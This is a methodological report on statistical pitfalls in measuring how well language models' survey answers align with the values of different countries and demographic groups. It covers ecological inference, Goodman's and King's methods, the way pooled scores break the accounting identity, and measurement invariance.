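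An alignment gap is a difference between two averages, so it can be large and precisely estimated even when people within each country vary widely. Neither side's figures show how much of the gap comes from composition. To measure that, researchers have to compare similar people in different countries.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, did this with answers to the World Values Survey. They formed subgroups such as women aged 18 to 24 in one country, then compared pairs of subgroups that differed in only one characteristic. For each pair, they measured how far apart the two sets of human answers were, using a Jensen-Shannon measure on which 0 means identical:

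| What differs within the pair | Mean difference in answers |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

A random pair of subgroups that differs in country is further apart than a random pair that differs in education about 82% of the time. Some subgroups had little more than ten members, and the answers of two small samples usually differ even when both come from the same population. This sampling noise raises all five figures, but it raises the smaller ones proportionally more, so it probably does not explain why country comes first.

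However, the matching is loose, because each subgroup combines a country with only two demographic characteristics, and religion is not one of the options. A young Ethiopian woman and a young Swedish woman count as matched even though the Ethiopian woman is far more likely to be religious, so some of the 0.478 may still come from population mix. Income is also relative. The survey asks people to place their household among others in their own country, so the same step on the scale can mean very different standards of living.

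The European result is stronger on this point because it adjusts for 15 variables, including religion. It also concerns alignment scores, while Jian and colleagues compared people only with each other in this analysis. A large difference in answers does not always produce an alignment gap. If everyone in one country chooses option 1, everyone in another chooses option 3 and the model chooses option 2, the two countries' answers differ about as much as the Jensen-Shannon measure allows, but their alignment scores are identical.

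## Ecological inference: what country averages can and cannot show

Comparing similar people in different countries requires individual records, but many alignment studies use only country averages, such as the answer percentages in GlobalOpinionQA. When a model gives a single answer to a question, these percentages are enough to calculate a country's mean alignment score on that question, and a census can supply the country's share of graduates. But a decomposition also needs separate mean scores for graduates and non-graduates, which neither source contains.

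In this report, ecological inference means estimating value alignment scores from figures for whole areas or countries. "Ecological" refers to groups of people, usually in one place, not the environment. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among countries must also hold among the people in them.

### Illiteracy in 1930 and the Wallace vote in 1968

Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, gave the classic demonstration, using the American census of 1930. Among people aged ten or over, about 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, compared with 3% of white Americans. The figures for immigrants and people born in the country were 10% and 3%. Robinson calculated both correlations among individuals, then among states and among the census's nine regions:

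| Unit | Being Black and being illiterate | Being foreign-born and being illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| States | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| Regions | 0.946 | −0.619 |

The first correlation is more than four times as strong among regions as among individuals, and the second changes sign. Immigrants were more likely than other Americans to be illiterate, but they tended to live in states where illiteracy was low.

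Robinson also derived a formula that connects the two kinds of correlation. For alignment, let $r$ be the correlation between having a degree and the alignment score among all individuals, and $r_w$ the average correlation within countries. Let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of the variance in degrees and in scores that lie between countries. The correlation between countries' averages, weighted by population, is then

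$$r_e = \frac{r - r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}.$$

Suppose country accounts for 5% of the variance in degrees and 20% of the variance in scores, and the correlation within countries is 0.15. If the correlation among all individuals is 0.20, the country-level correlation is 0.69. If the correlation among all individuals is 0.10, the country-level correlation is −0.31. A small change in a weak individual correlation can therefore mean a large change in the country-level correlation, including a change of sign.

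In the 1968 presidential election, George Wallace, a segregationist third-party candidate, won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, compare his vote across counties in two neighbouring states. Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents in South Carolina but better in such counties in North Carolina, so someone with only the county figures might conclude that Black North Carolinians liked him.

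Black voters almost certainly did not favour Wallace. In an academic survey of the election, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederacy reported voting for him. The misleading pattern arose because White North Carolinians supported him more in places where more of their neighbours were Black.

### Two unknowns and one equation

Let $s_c$ be the share of graduates in country $c$, $g_c$ their mean score and $n_c$ the mean score of non-graduates. By the accounting identity, the country's mean is

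$$\bar{A}_c = s_c\,g_c + (1 - s_c)\,n_c.$$

The researcher knows $\bar{A}_c$ and $s_c$ but not the two groups' mean scores. If a country's mean is 0.62 and 40% of its people are graduates, graduates and non-graduates could average 0.68 and 0.58, or 0.62 each, or 0.56 and 0.66. Adding countries does not help by itself, because each one adds one equation and two unknowns.

The identity does rule out some values. Suppose that 30% of a country's people agree with the model on some item and 20% of its people are graduates. If every graduate agrees, graduates supply 20 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 10 must come from the 80% who are not graduates, so 10/80 = 0.125 of non-graduates agree. If no graduate agrees, the figure is 30/80 = 0.375. Non-graduates' agreement is therefore between 0.125 and 0.375, while graduates' agreement could be anything from 0 to 1. Duncan and Davis described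 these limits in 1953. For any score between 0 and 1, the limits for graduates are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{A}_c - (1 - s_c)}{s_c}\right) \le g_c \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{\bar{A}_c}{s_c}\right).$$

For country B in the first example, with a mean of 0.604 and 20% graduates, the bounds put the non-graduate mean between 0.505 and 0.755. They do not narrow the possible range for the graduate mean, which is actually 0.70. Even if we knew that both means lay between 0.5 and 0.8, the graduate mean could still be anywhere in that range.

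The bounds are tight only for a category that contains nearly everyone. If 95% of a country's people share a religion and the country's mean is 0.60, the majority's mean must lie between 0.579 and 0.632. This is useful for many countries, but the mean of the other 5% could still be anywhere on the scale, so the bounds can't show whether religion makes a difference there.

With more than one variable, the bounds get wider. Published statistics usually give the shares of graduates and of religious people, but not the share of people who are both. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (Moon, 2025) derives bounds for this situation and applies them to exam results from Rhode Island school districts. The bounds on how much pass rates differ between kinds of students were very wide, and assumptions about which students do better narrowed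 them only slightly. The data were also inconsistent with the assumption that students of the same kind pass at the same rate in every district.

Moon argues that without further assumptions we can never rule out a difference of zero between two kinds of people, because everyone in a district might have the district's average result. This is true within a single district or country that contains both kinds, but not always across a whole population. If one country consisted entirely of graduates and another entirely of non-graduates, their means would give us the difference exactly. Real countries are never this segregated by education, so Moon's conclusion is close to the truth for alignment scores.

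### Goodman's regression and King's method

To get a single estimate instead of a range, a researcher has to assume that countries resemble one another in some way. The oldest method is named after Leo Goodman, who described it in the 1950s. The researcher plots each country's mean score against its share of graduates, draws the best-fitting straight line and extends it to 0% and 100%. The line's height at 0% is the estimate for non-graduates, and its height at 100% is the estimate for graduates.

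With only countries A and B, the line passes through 0.604 at 20% graduates and 0.680 at 60%. Extending it to 0% and 100% graduates gives estimates of 0.566 for non-graduates and 0.756 for graduates. The estimated difference is 0.19, but the true differences are 0.10 in A and 0.12 in B.

The error arises because people in A score higher than people with the same education in B. To see this in general, suppose that graduates lead non-graduates by $d$ in every country, but that everyone's score also rises with the country's share of graduates, so that $n_c = \alpha + \delta s_c$. The country's mean is then

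$$\bar{A}_c = \alpha + (d + \delta)\,s_c.$$

The slope of the line is $d + \delta$, and country averages alone cannot show how much comes from each term. If the graduates' lead, $d$, is 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.20, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.25. Goodman's method takes this slope as the difference between the groups, which is five times too large. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the method has worked. The term $d$ produces the composition effect and $\delta$ produces the within-group effect, which are the two effects a decomposition tries to separate.

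Goodman's method works if $\delta$ is zero, meaning that a category's mean score is unrelated to how common the category is. Graduates' mean score, for example, may vary between countries as long as it doesn't depend on the share of graduates. Goodman warned against taking a condition like this for granted.

Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* combined the regression with the Duncan-Davis bounds. His method applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person agrees with the model on an item. It treats each area's two unknown rates as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. The researcher estimates the distribution's centre and spread from all the areas, then finds the most likely pair of rates that satisfies each area's equation. Unlike Goodman's line, this method gives an estimate for every area and never produces an impossible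 value.

However, King's model draws every area's rates from the same distribution, whatever the area's share of graduates. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it therefore relies on the same assumption as Goodman's. If that assumption is true, King's model often makes better use of the data, but it can't correct the bias that results when the assumption is false.

### Is the assumption plausible for values?

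McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, call the assumption "strong and implausible" when a researcher adjusts for nothing else. For air pollution, for instance, it implies that poor people in Los Angeles and in rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average. For alignment, it would mean that graduates in highly educated countries agree with the model as much as graduates elsewhere do.

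This assumption is hard to believe about values. A country's laws, schools and media influence people at every level of education, and they tend to change along with education. Countries that expanded their universities early often also became richer and more secular, which may have changed the views of people who never went to university. The European evidence also counts against the assumption, because most of the gaps between countries remained when Wightman and colleagues compared people with similar characteristics. Those remaining gaps would not bias the inference if they were unrelated to countries' shares of graduates, but that would be surprising.

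A weaker version of the assumption requires this only among countries that are alike in other respects. If $Z_c$ stands for a country's recorded features, such as its wealth and region, and $N_c$ for its population, the condition is

$$E[g_c \mid Z_c, s_c, N_c] = E[g_c \mid Z_c],$$

and likewise for $n_c$. Among countries with the same wealth and region, knowing the share of graduates should not help us to predict how graduates score.

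This version is more believable but harder to use, because the countries must still differ in their share of graduates after the researcher has adjusted for everything else. Kuriwaki and McCartan use the Wallace vote to illustrate the problem. Adjusting for the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 would be sensible, but that share predicts the share of Black residents in 1968 so well that very little variation would be left to learn from.

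This problem would be severe in alignment studies, because countries with many graduates are mostly rich and well connected, and there are only a few dozen countries to compare. It would be even worse for gender, because nearly every country is about half female, so country averages can show almost nothing about whether women or men agree with a model more.

### A doubly robust estimator

McCartan and Kuriwaki developed a method that can adjust for many features of an area without assuming that their effects follow straight lines. It is an ecological version of the doubly robust estimates that economists use for wage gaps. For alignment scores, it would work as follows:

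1. Fit a regression that predicts each country's mean score from its demographic shares, letting the score of each category vary flexibly with the country's other features.
2. Use the regression to predict what each country's mean would be if everyone in it were a graduate.
3. Calculate a set of weights for the countries, which play the part that inverse propensity weights play with individual data.
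4. Multiply each country's prediction error from the first step by its weight, and use the results to correct the predictions.
5. Average the corrected predictions, counting each country's prediction in proportion to its number of graduates.

Double robustness protects only against using the wrong formula for the recorded features. If graduates score higher in highly educated countries because of something the researcher did not record, the estimate will still be wrong.

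McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore added a way to calculate how much bias an unrecorded feature could cause. The maximum bias depends on how well the feature would predict both the areas' outcomes and their demographic shares. Researchers can judge how much bias is realistic by leaving out recorded features one at a time. In the Wallace data, leaving out each county's state could cause a bias of nearly 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the estimate is close to worthless.

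### Tests against known answers

Ecological estimates are usually impossible to check, because researchers make them only when they lack individual data. Kuriwaki and McCartan found two cases with individual records. They reduced the records to averages, applied ecological inference methods and compared the estimates with the true values.

In the first case, they used the party and race of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, averaged within each of 2,465 precincts. In reality, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's method put the gap at 72 points. The doubly robust method, which adjusted for education, income, age, population density and distance from a city or university, reduced the error by six points but still overstated the gap. Its estimate for white voters was 17.5%, with a 95% confidence interval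 of 15.9% to 19.1%, just below the true figure.

The main reason is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters in mixed ones. Those precincts have the most influence on the line's value at 100% Black, although many Black voters live elsewhere. Small groups cause a different problem. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so every estimate for Hispanic voters is an extrapolation. Goodman's method underestimated the share of Hispanic voters who were Democrats, and King's overestimated it.

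The second case concerns people who vote for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. In ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020, 5.2% of those who chose a major-party presidential candidate did this. The methods tended to underestimate this share. In the part of one Wisconsin district with available data, 16% of Joe Biden's voters supported the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher, but a straight line fitted to the precinct results gives 9%. The same line implies that 102% of Donald Trump's voters supported Gallagher. The errors here arose because voters were least likely to split their votes in precincts where nearly everyone supported the same presidential candidate.

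In both cases, the methods made groups look more different from each other than they were. This suggests that country averages might also exaggerate the difference between graduates and non-graduates, if graduates agree with a model most in the countries where they are most common. But the direction of the error depends on that condition, and nobody has shown that it holds for alignment. An analyst could test this directly with the European Social Survey by averaging the individual scores by country, applying these methods to the averages, and comparing the estimates with the actual scores of graduates and non-graduates. With 30 countries instead of 2,465 precincts, the estimates would probably be less accurate than in North Carolina.

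### Assuming a direction instead of a number

A more cautious approach is to assume only the direction of an effect. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, start from two estimates with opposite assumptions. Goodman's regression assumes that people in the same category do not differ systematically between areas with different mixes. The "neighbourhood model" assumes that people in the same area do not differ by category, so graduates score higher overall only if more of them live in high-scoring areas. The neighbourhood estimate is always a fixed fraction of Goodman's. For the difference between graduates and non-graduates,

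$$D_{\text{neighbourhood}} = \gamma\,D_{\text{Goodman}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the variance in having a degree that lies between areas.

The true difference lies between these two estimates under a condition that Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement. If graduates score higher than their compatriots, the condition requires that graduates and non-graduates alike also score higher, on average, where graduates are more common. If graduates score lower, both groups must score lower, on average, where graduates are more common. The researcher doesn't need to know the direction in advance, because the sign of Goodman's estimate shows it.

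They applied this to Covid-19 vaccination in American counties and bounded the vaccination rate between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans. Their bounds on the gap between the parties were about 67% narrower than the Duncan-Davis bounds and, unlike those bounds, excluded zero. They supported their assumption with a theoretical argument about local policies and norms, and checked it in the health records of about a million people, which they had linked to voter registration. Even this approach was therefore credible partly because of individual data.

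The hypothetical countries show what happens when contextual reinforcement holds and when it doesn't. The second row uses the scores from the example of Simpson's paradox, and the populations in each pair are of equal size:

| Countries | Neighbourhood estimate | Goodman's estimate | True difference between graduates and non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.032 | 0.190 | 0.122 |
| A and C | 0.012 | 0.070 | 0.112 |

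In the first pair, people in A score higher than people in B with the same education, and the true difference lies inside the bounds. In the second pair, people in A score lower than people in C with the same education, although A has more graduates, and the true difference lies outside the bounds.

For two countries, contextual reinforcement amounts to assuming that the composition effect and the within-group effect have the same sign, so it is a poor starting point for testing whether they have opposite signs.

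### Alignment, wealth and internet access

Researchers often correlate countries' alignment scores with national characteristics. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest because of the age of the model, is by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*. They put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, collecting 1,000 responses to each. For each of 65 nations, they then calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the nation's average answers. Finally, they correlated these similarity figures with other facts about the nations:

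| National characteristic | Correlation with similarity to GPT |
|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States (49 nations) | −0.70 |
| Human Development Index | 0.85 |
| GDP per capita (logarithm) | 0.85 |
| Share of people using the internet | 0.69 |

The pattern is strong, and the result for cultural distance held after adjustment for the similarity of neighbouring nations. It supports the conclusion that GPT's answers were closer to the average answers of countries that are rich, developed and culturally similar to the United States, but it doesn't show that rich or well-connected people agreed with GPT more than their compatriots did.

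Atari and colleagues had individual answers from 94,278 people, but their main analysis used national averages. A correlation with a national average is not an average of individual scores, so their similarity measure can't be divided among a nation's people afterwards. This means Goodman's method lacks even the single equation it relies on.

They suggest that training data is the likely cause, since people in poorer countries are less likely to use the internet and to write the text that models learn from. If this worked through individuals, we might expect people who spend more time online to agree with models more than other people in their country do. In Europe, Wightman and colleagues found higher scores both among people who spend the most time online and among those who spend the least. The explanation could still be right, because internet users may write text that reflects their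 whole country's culture. But nobody could have predicted the individual pattern from a correlation of 0.69 between nations.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models with the populations of countries that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It measured "educated" by a country's average years of schooling, so a correlation with this measure describes countries with long schooling, not educated people. Researchers learned from individual scores, not country averages, that educated Europeans agree with current models more than other Europeans do.

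Later work still uses country-level correlations, often to study how well a model predicts people's answers when asked to. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), for instance, relates four models' accuracy to five characteristics of 88 to 90 societies. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports smaller errors in countries with higher incomes and more internet use, and attributes this to unrepresentative training data. Income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, and the correlations can't show whether training data explains the rest.

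Jian and colleagues asked nine open models to answer as members of particular groups in 59 countries. They found that most models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. They describe these correlations as diagnostic associations, not causal estimates.

They also measured accuracy separately for each of their 2,420 subgroups before averaging the results by country. Every subgroup counted equally, whatever its size, so a rich country's larger number of graduates had less influence on its figure than it would in an ordinary mean. To the extent that the countries had the same subgroups, this roughly standardises the results by age, gender, education and income. Those four variables are therefore less likely to explain the correlation with national wealth, but religion and other characteristics could still contribute.

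Jian and colleagues also found that a correlation with wealth is a poor measure of how unequal countries' scores are. When they gave the models extra information about each group's opinions, differences in accuracy between countries shrank for almost every model, but for one of them, ChatGLM3-6B, accuracy became more closely associated with the national characteristics. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with wealth, not how much it rises. Three countries with scores of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 in order of wealth have the same rank correlation as three with scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80.

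### Reading countries off individuals

The opposite mistake is assuming that a pattern among individuals must also hold among countries. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief in epidemiology that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth than associations among groups. Warnings about the ecological fallacy have encouraged this belief.

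Robinson's data on immigrants show that inferences between individuals and groups can fail in either direction. Someone who knew only that immigrants were more often illiterate would have wrongly predicted more illiteracy in states with more immigrants. Similarly, even if graduates outscore non-graduates in every country, a country with more graduates can have a lower mean score if its people score lower than people with the same education elsewhere.

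Some influences on alignment exist only at the level of countries. Everyone in a country lives under the same constitution and has access to much the same national media, so comparing individuals within one country can't show what difference these make, however large the sample. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* similarly notes that a group's characteristics can affect its members' health outcomes.

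### When individual records solve the problem

With microdata, a researcher can average the scores of graduates and non-graduates directly, without Goodman's regression or its successors. The main surveys publish individual records, so most studies that report only country averages could also have reported category averages. This would have taken little extra work because the models' answers stay the same.

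The problem returns if the file lacks the characteristic of interest. For example, the World Values Survey records income only in relative terms, so researchers can't use it to compare the scores of people with the same standard of living in Egypt and the United States. Similarly, a company might know how satisfied its users are in each country but not their education or religion. It could link census figures to those averages, but it would then face the same equation with two unknowns, and its users may differ from the census population in education and religion.

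Microdata that are too few or too unrepresentative to answer the question can still help test an assumption, as the health records did for vaccination. Even a small survey recording both education and alignment in a handful of countries could show whether graduates score higher where graduates are more common.

Even with microdata, a question about countries remains a question about countries. The data of Atari and colleagues cover 94,278 people but only 65 nations, so a test of whether national internet access affects alignment has 65 cases to compare. Interviewing more people in the same nations would measure each nation's mean more precisely but wouldn't add cases. Repeated survey waves can help because access changes over time within a country, though so do its wealth, schools and politics.

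## Gaps produced by how groups answer, not by what they value

Similar people in two countries can have different alignment scores even if their values are the same. The gap may come from the way the score combines answers, how readily people choose the ends of a scale, a question whose meaning changes in translation, or the choice of questions and prompts. Adjusting for population mix does not reliably remove any of these effects.

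### Why pooled scores do not add up

Suppose half of a country's people always answer yes to a question, the other half always answer no, and a model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The OpinionQA formula gives each half a score of 0.5, because half of the model's answers would have to change to match it. The whole country scores 1, because its combined distribution is the same as the model's. Pooled-distribution scores therefore violate the accounting identity, in which a country's mean is the weighted average of its category means.

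The country scores higher than its halves because they differ from the model in opposite directions, and pooling cancels the differences. To see this in general, let $F_m(j)$ be the share of the model's answers at option $j$ or lower, and $F_{ck}(j)$ the same share for category $k$ in country $c$. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the sum of $|F_m(j) - F_{ck}(j)|$ over the steps of the scale. For the whole country, the share at option $j$ or lower is the average of the category shares, weighted by the population mix $s_{ck}$. The size of an average can't exceed the average of the sizes, so

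$$\sum_j \Big|F_m(j) - \sum_k s_{ck}F_{ck}(j)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_k s_{ck} \sum_j \big|F_m(j) - F_{ck}(j)\big|.$$

A country's distance from the model is never greater than the average distance of its categories, because the distance measure is convex. The score is one minus the distance, so pooling the categories can raise the score above their average but cannot lower it below that average.

The two sides are equal if, at every step of the scale, all the categories lie on the same side of the model. This is always true when the model gives a single answer, so the problem arises only in studies that use the model's whole distribution of answers, such as the ranking by Liu and colleagues that put Egypt 0.11 below the United States.

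A decomposition of pooled scores needs an extra term for this. Let $\mathcal{A}_c$ be country $c$'s pooled score, $\mathcal{A}_{ck}$ the pooled score of its category $k$, and

$$B_c = \mathcal{A}_c - \sum_k s_{ck}\,\mathcal{A}_{ck}$$

the amount that pooling adds. The gap between two countries is then

$$\mathcal{A}_a - \mathcal{A}_b = \text{composition effect} + \text{within-group effect} + (B_a - B_b),$$

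where the first two terms use the category scores in the usual way.

The extra term can be the whole gap. Suppose that 90% of secular people and 10% of religious people answer yes in both countries, and that the model again splits evenly:

| | Secular share | Score of each category | Share answering yes | Pooled score | Added by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
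| Country B | 90% | 0.60 | 82% | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The gap is 0.32. Secular and religious people both score 0.60 in both countries, so the composition and within-group effects are zero. But the countries differ only in their population mix, so the extra term is not a difference between similar people.

An analyst with microdata can avoid the mistake by reweighting before pooling. If we reweight B's respondents to match A's mix and then pool their answers, 50% say yes and B scores 1.00, the same as A. The difference between B's original and reweighted scores, 0.32, is the part of the gap that comes from the mix.

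Another option is to compare each respondent separately with the model's distribution and average the results. This restores the accounting identity, but it doesn't measure how well the model matches the national distribution. In the country that splits evenly between yes and no, every person would score 0.5, even though the model reproduces the national distribution perfectly. Publishing both the pooled and the averaged scores for each country shows how much a ranking depends on pooling.

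The rule that pooling never lowers a score fails for the Jensen-Shannon distance used in GlobalOpinionQA, because that distance is the square root of a convex function and may not be convex itself. If a model always chooses the first of two options, people who always choose that option score 1 and people who always choose the other score 0. A country split evenly between these groups scores 0.44, below the two groups' average of 0.5.

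Small samples also lower scores because the distance measure is convex. Suppose a category's true distribution is 50% yes, exactly like the model's. Most samples of ten people will not contain exactly five who say yes, and an error in either direction adds distance. The expected score is about 0.88 with ten respondents and 0.99 with 1,000, so small categories seem less aligned than large ones even when they are not. Analysts can test for this by drawing equally small samples from the larger categories and scoring those.

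A high pooled score also doesn't mean that the model combines answers the way people do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model answer like particular groups in the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning the model on text written by each group matched the answers to individual questions better than describing the group in the prompt did. Prompting was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method did this well. Libovický found the same conflict in a Mistral model. In the set-up that came closest to American averages, the correlations between answers differed from Americans' by 1.62, on a measure where pairs of human populations differ by 0.64 to 0.95.

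### Scores that favour moderate answers

Scoring people one at a time removes the problem of pooling, but a group's score can still depend on how widely its answers are spread. For example, a model might always pick 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person's score is 1 minus the distance between their answer and the model's, as a fraction of the scale's four-step range. A group in which everyone picks 3 scores 1, while a group in which half pick 1 and half pick 5 scores 0.5, even though both groups have an average answer of 3.

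The effect depends on the model's position:

| Person's answer | Model always picks 3 | Model picks at random | Model always picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Moderate people score higher whether the model picks the midpoint or picks at random. If the model always picks 1, a group's score depends only on its average answer, so both groups above score 0.5.

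Whether such a gap is an artefact depends on why people choose the ends of the scale. Someone who "agrees strongly" that gay couples should be able to adopt may care more about it than someone who merely "agrees", in which case the gap reflects a real difference. Or they may care equally and differ only in how forcefully they express themselves. The alignment score is the same in both cases.

### Entropy and the older models

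The best-known evidence that spread can determine alignment comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023, revised 2024). They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey of people's circumstances. They recorded the probability of each answer option and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

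Many models favoured whichever answer had the letter A. The order of the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, seem to represent a population with far too many or far too few women. To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities.

They measured spread by normalised entropy. If a share $p_i$ of a group chooses option $i$ out of $k$, this is

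$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all the options are equally popular. After the averaging, models trained only to predict text had an entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

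A model that spreads its answers evenly appears most aligned with groups whose answers are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across American states, and again using the questions and scores from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without instruction training were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups had the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whose views the models reflected poorly, had the least evenly spread answers of any age group and marital status, respectively.

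On a yes-or-no question, a model whose answers are evenly split has the same alignment score with a group that is 90% in favour as with a group that is 90% against. A gap between two groups would then show only that one is more united than the other. This is a serious problem for explanations that attribute such gaps to training data.

However, the result applies to older models and to answer probabilities. The newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3. In the results before averaging over answer orders, the three models with the most training computation did not follow the pattern in the opinion surveys. Current models also give much more consistent answers. When Wightman and colleagues asked each European question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its most frequent answer only 5% of the time. DeepSeek V4, the least consistent of the ten models, did so about 25% of the time.

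### Midpoint answers in the European data

Consistent models can still align better with moderate people if they keep choosing the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They calculated each respondent's "extremeness", the average distance of the person's answers from the midpoint, and plotted it against alignment for each model. They also invented a model that always picks the midpoint and scored demographic groups against it. The gaps between groups in these scores reflect only how far from the middle each group tends to answer.

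People with more extreme answers had clearly lower scores with Mistral Large and one version of Claude (Opus 4.7 in the main text, Opus 4.6 in the appendix), both of which tend to answer near the middle. Demographic groups also differed in extremeness. But the midpoint model did not reproduce the main pattern of gaps, and Wightman and colleagues conclude that extremeness could explain part of the results for some groups but not the core findings.

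This is good evidence against the idea that answering style alone explains the European results. Eight of the ten models showed no such clear relationship, yet the gaps between groups were similar across models. The test is less informative about individual pairs of countries, because the published results for the midpoint model cover only demographic groups. To learn whether extremeness explains Sweden's lead over Bulgaria, an analyst should score both countries against the midpoint model and report that gap next to the real one.

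A second check is to add extremeness as a variable in the decomposition, measured on questions outside the alignment score so that the same answers don't determine both. If the within-group effect shrinks when we compare people who are equally extreme on unrelated topics, answering style is a likely explanation. The average variance of a group's answers, divided by the square of each scale's range, is also worth publishing. Williams and colleagues use this measure to compare the diversity of models' and people's answers. On a five-point scale, it is 0 when everyone in a group picks 3 and 0.25, the maximum, when the group splits evenly between 1 and 5.

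### A country pattern attributed to distribution shape

The spread of answers can also make some countries easier to imitate. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three small models to answer one World Values Survey question as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States. The question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of the real people, divided by the scale's range:

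| People in | Bielik-11B (Polish model) | Gemma3-12B (American model) | Qwen3-4B (Chinese model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

The Polish and American models were closest to China. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to how the answers are distributed. In China, 52% of people chose 1, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can come close to the whole population. Slovaks' and Americans' answers are spread across the scale, so no single answer is close to most of them.

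They did not test this explanation, but some arithmetic supports it. The average Chinese answer is 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would have a distance of (2.8 − 1)/9 = 0.20, about the same as Bielik's and Gemma's. But the shape helps only a model that gives low answers for Chinese people, as Bielik did. Qwen gave high ones and had the worst result of all.

The figure for Gemma is harder to understand. According to the text, Gemma answered 7 for nearly everyone, including Chinese people. A model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47 from the Chinese population as a whole, more than twice the reported 0.199, so either the description or the number seems to be wrong.

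To test whether the shape of a country's answer distribution explains its score, a researcher can calculate the smallest distance that any constant answer could achieve for that country, which is the distance from the median answer. If the countries' actual scores follow the same order as these minimum distances, the ranking may show only which populations are easiest to match with one answer.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

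Two people with the same values may give different answers because they understand a question differently. Survey researchers study this problem under the name of measurement invariance. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying value that several questions measure together:

$$x_p = \tau_c + \lambda_c\,v_p + e_p.$$

Here $x_p$ is person $p$'s answer to one question, $v_p$ is how much the person cares about the value, and $e_p$ is everything else that affects the answer. $\lambda_c$ is how strongly answers in country $c$ depend on $v_p$, and $\tau_c$ is the answer that someone with $v_p = 0$ would give there.

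There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

1. **Configural invariance:** the same questions measure the same values in every country.
2. **Metric invariance:** $\lambda_c$ is also equal across countries, so a change in the value has the same effect on answers everywhere.
3. **Scalar invariance:** $\tau_c$ is equal too, so people with the same values give the same answers on average.

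Comparing countries' average values requires scalar invariance. Suppose a translation makes a description sound more ordinary, so everyone in one country answers half a point closer to "very much like me" on a six-point scale. If the model's answer is "very much like me", the country's alignment score on that question rises by 0.5/6 = 0.083, even though nobody's values have changed.

In a study with about 40 questions, a shift of this size on one question would change the overall mean by only 0.002, and shifts in random directions would tend to cancel out. Shifts in the same direction on many questions are a bigger problem. The European Social Survey has 21 descriptions of imaginary people that share one answer scale. If the half-point shift applied to all 21 and the model always answered "very much like me", the country's mean would rise by about 0.04, almost half of Sweden's lead over Bulgaria.

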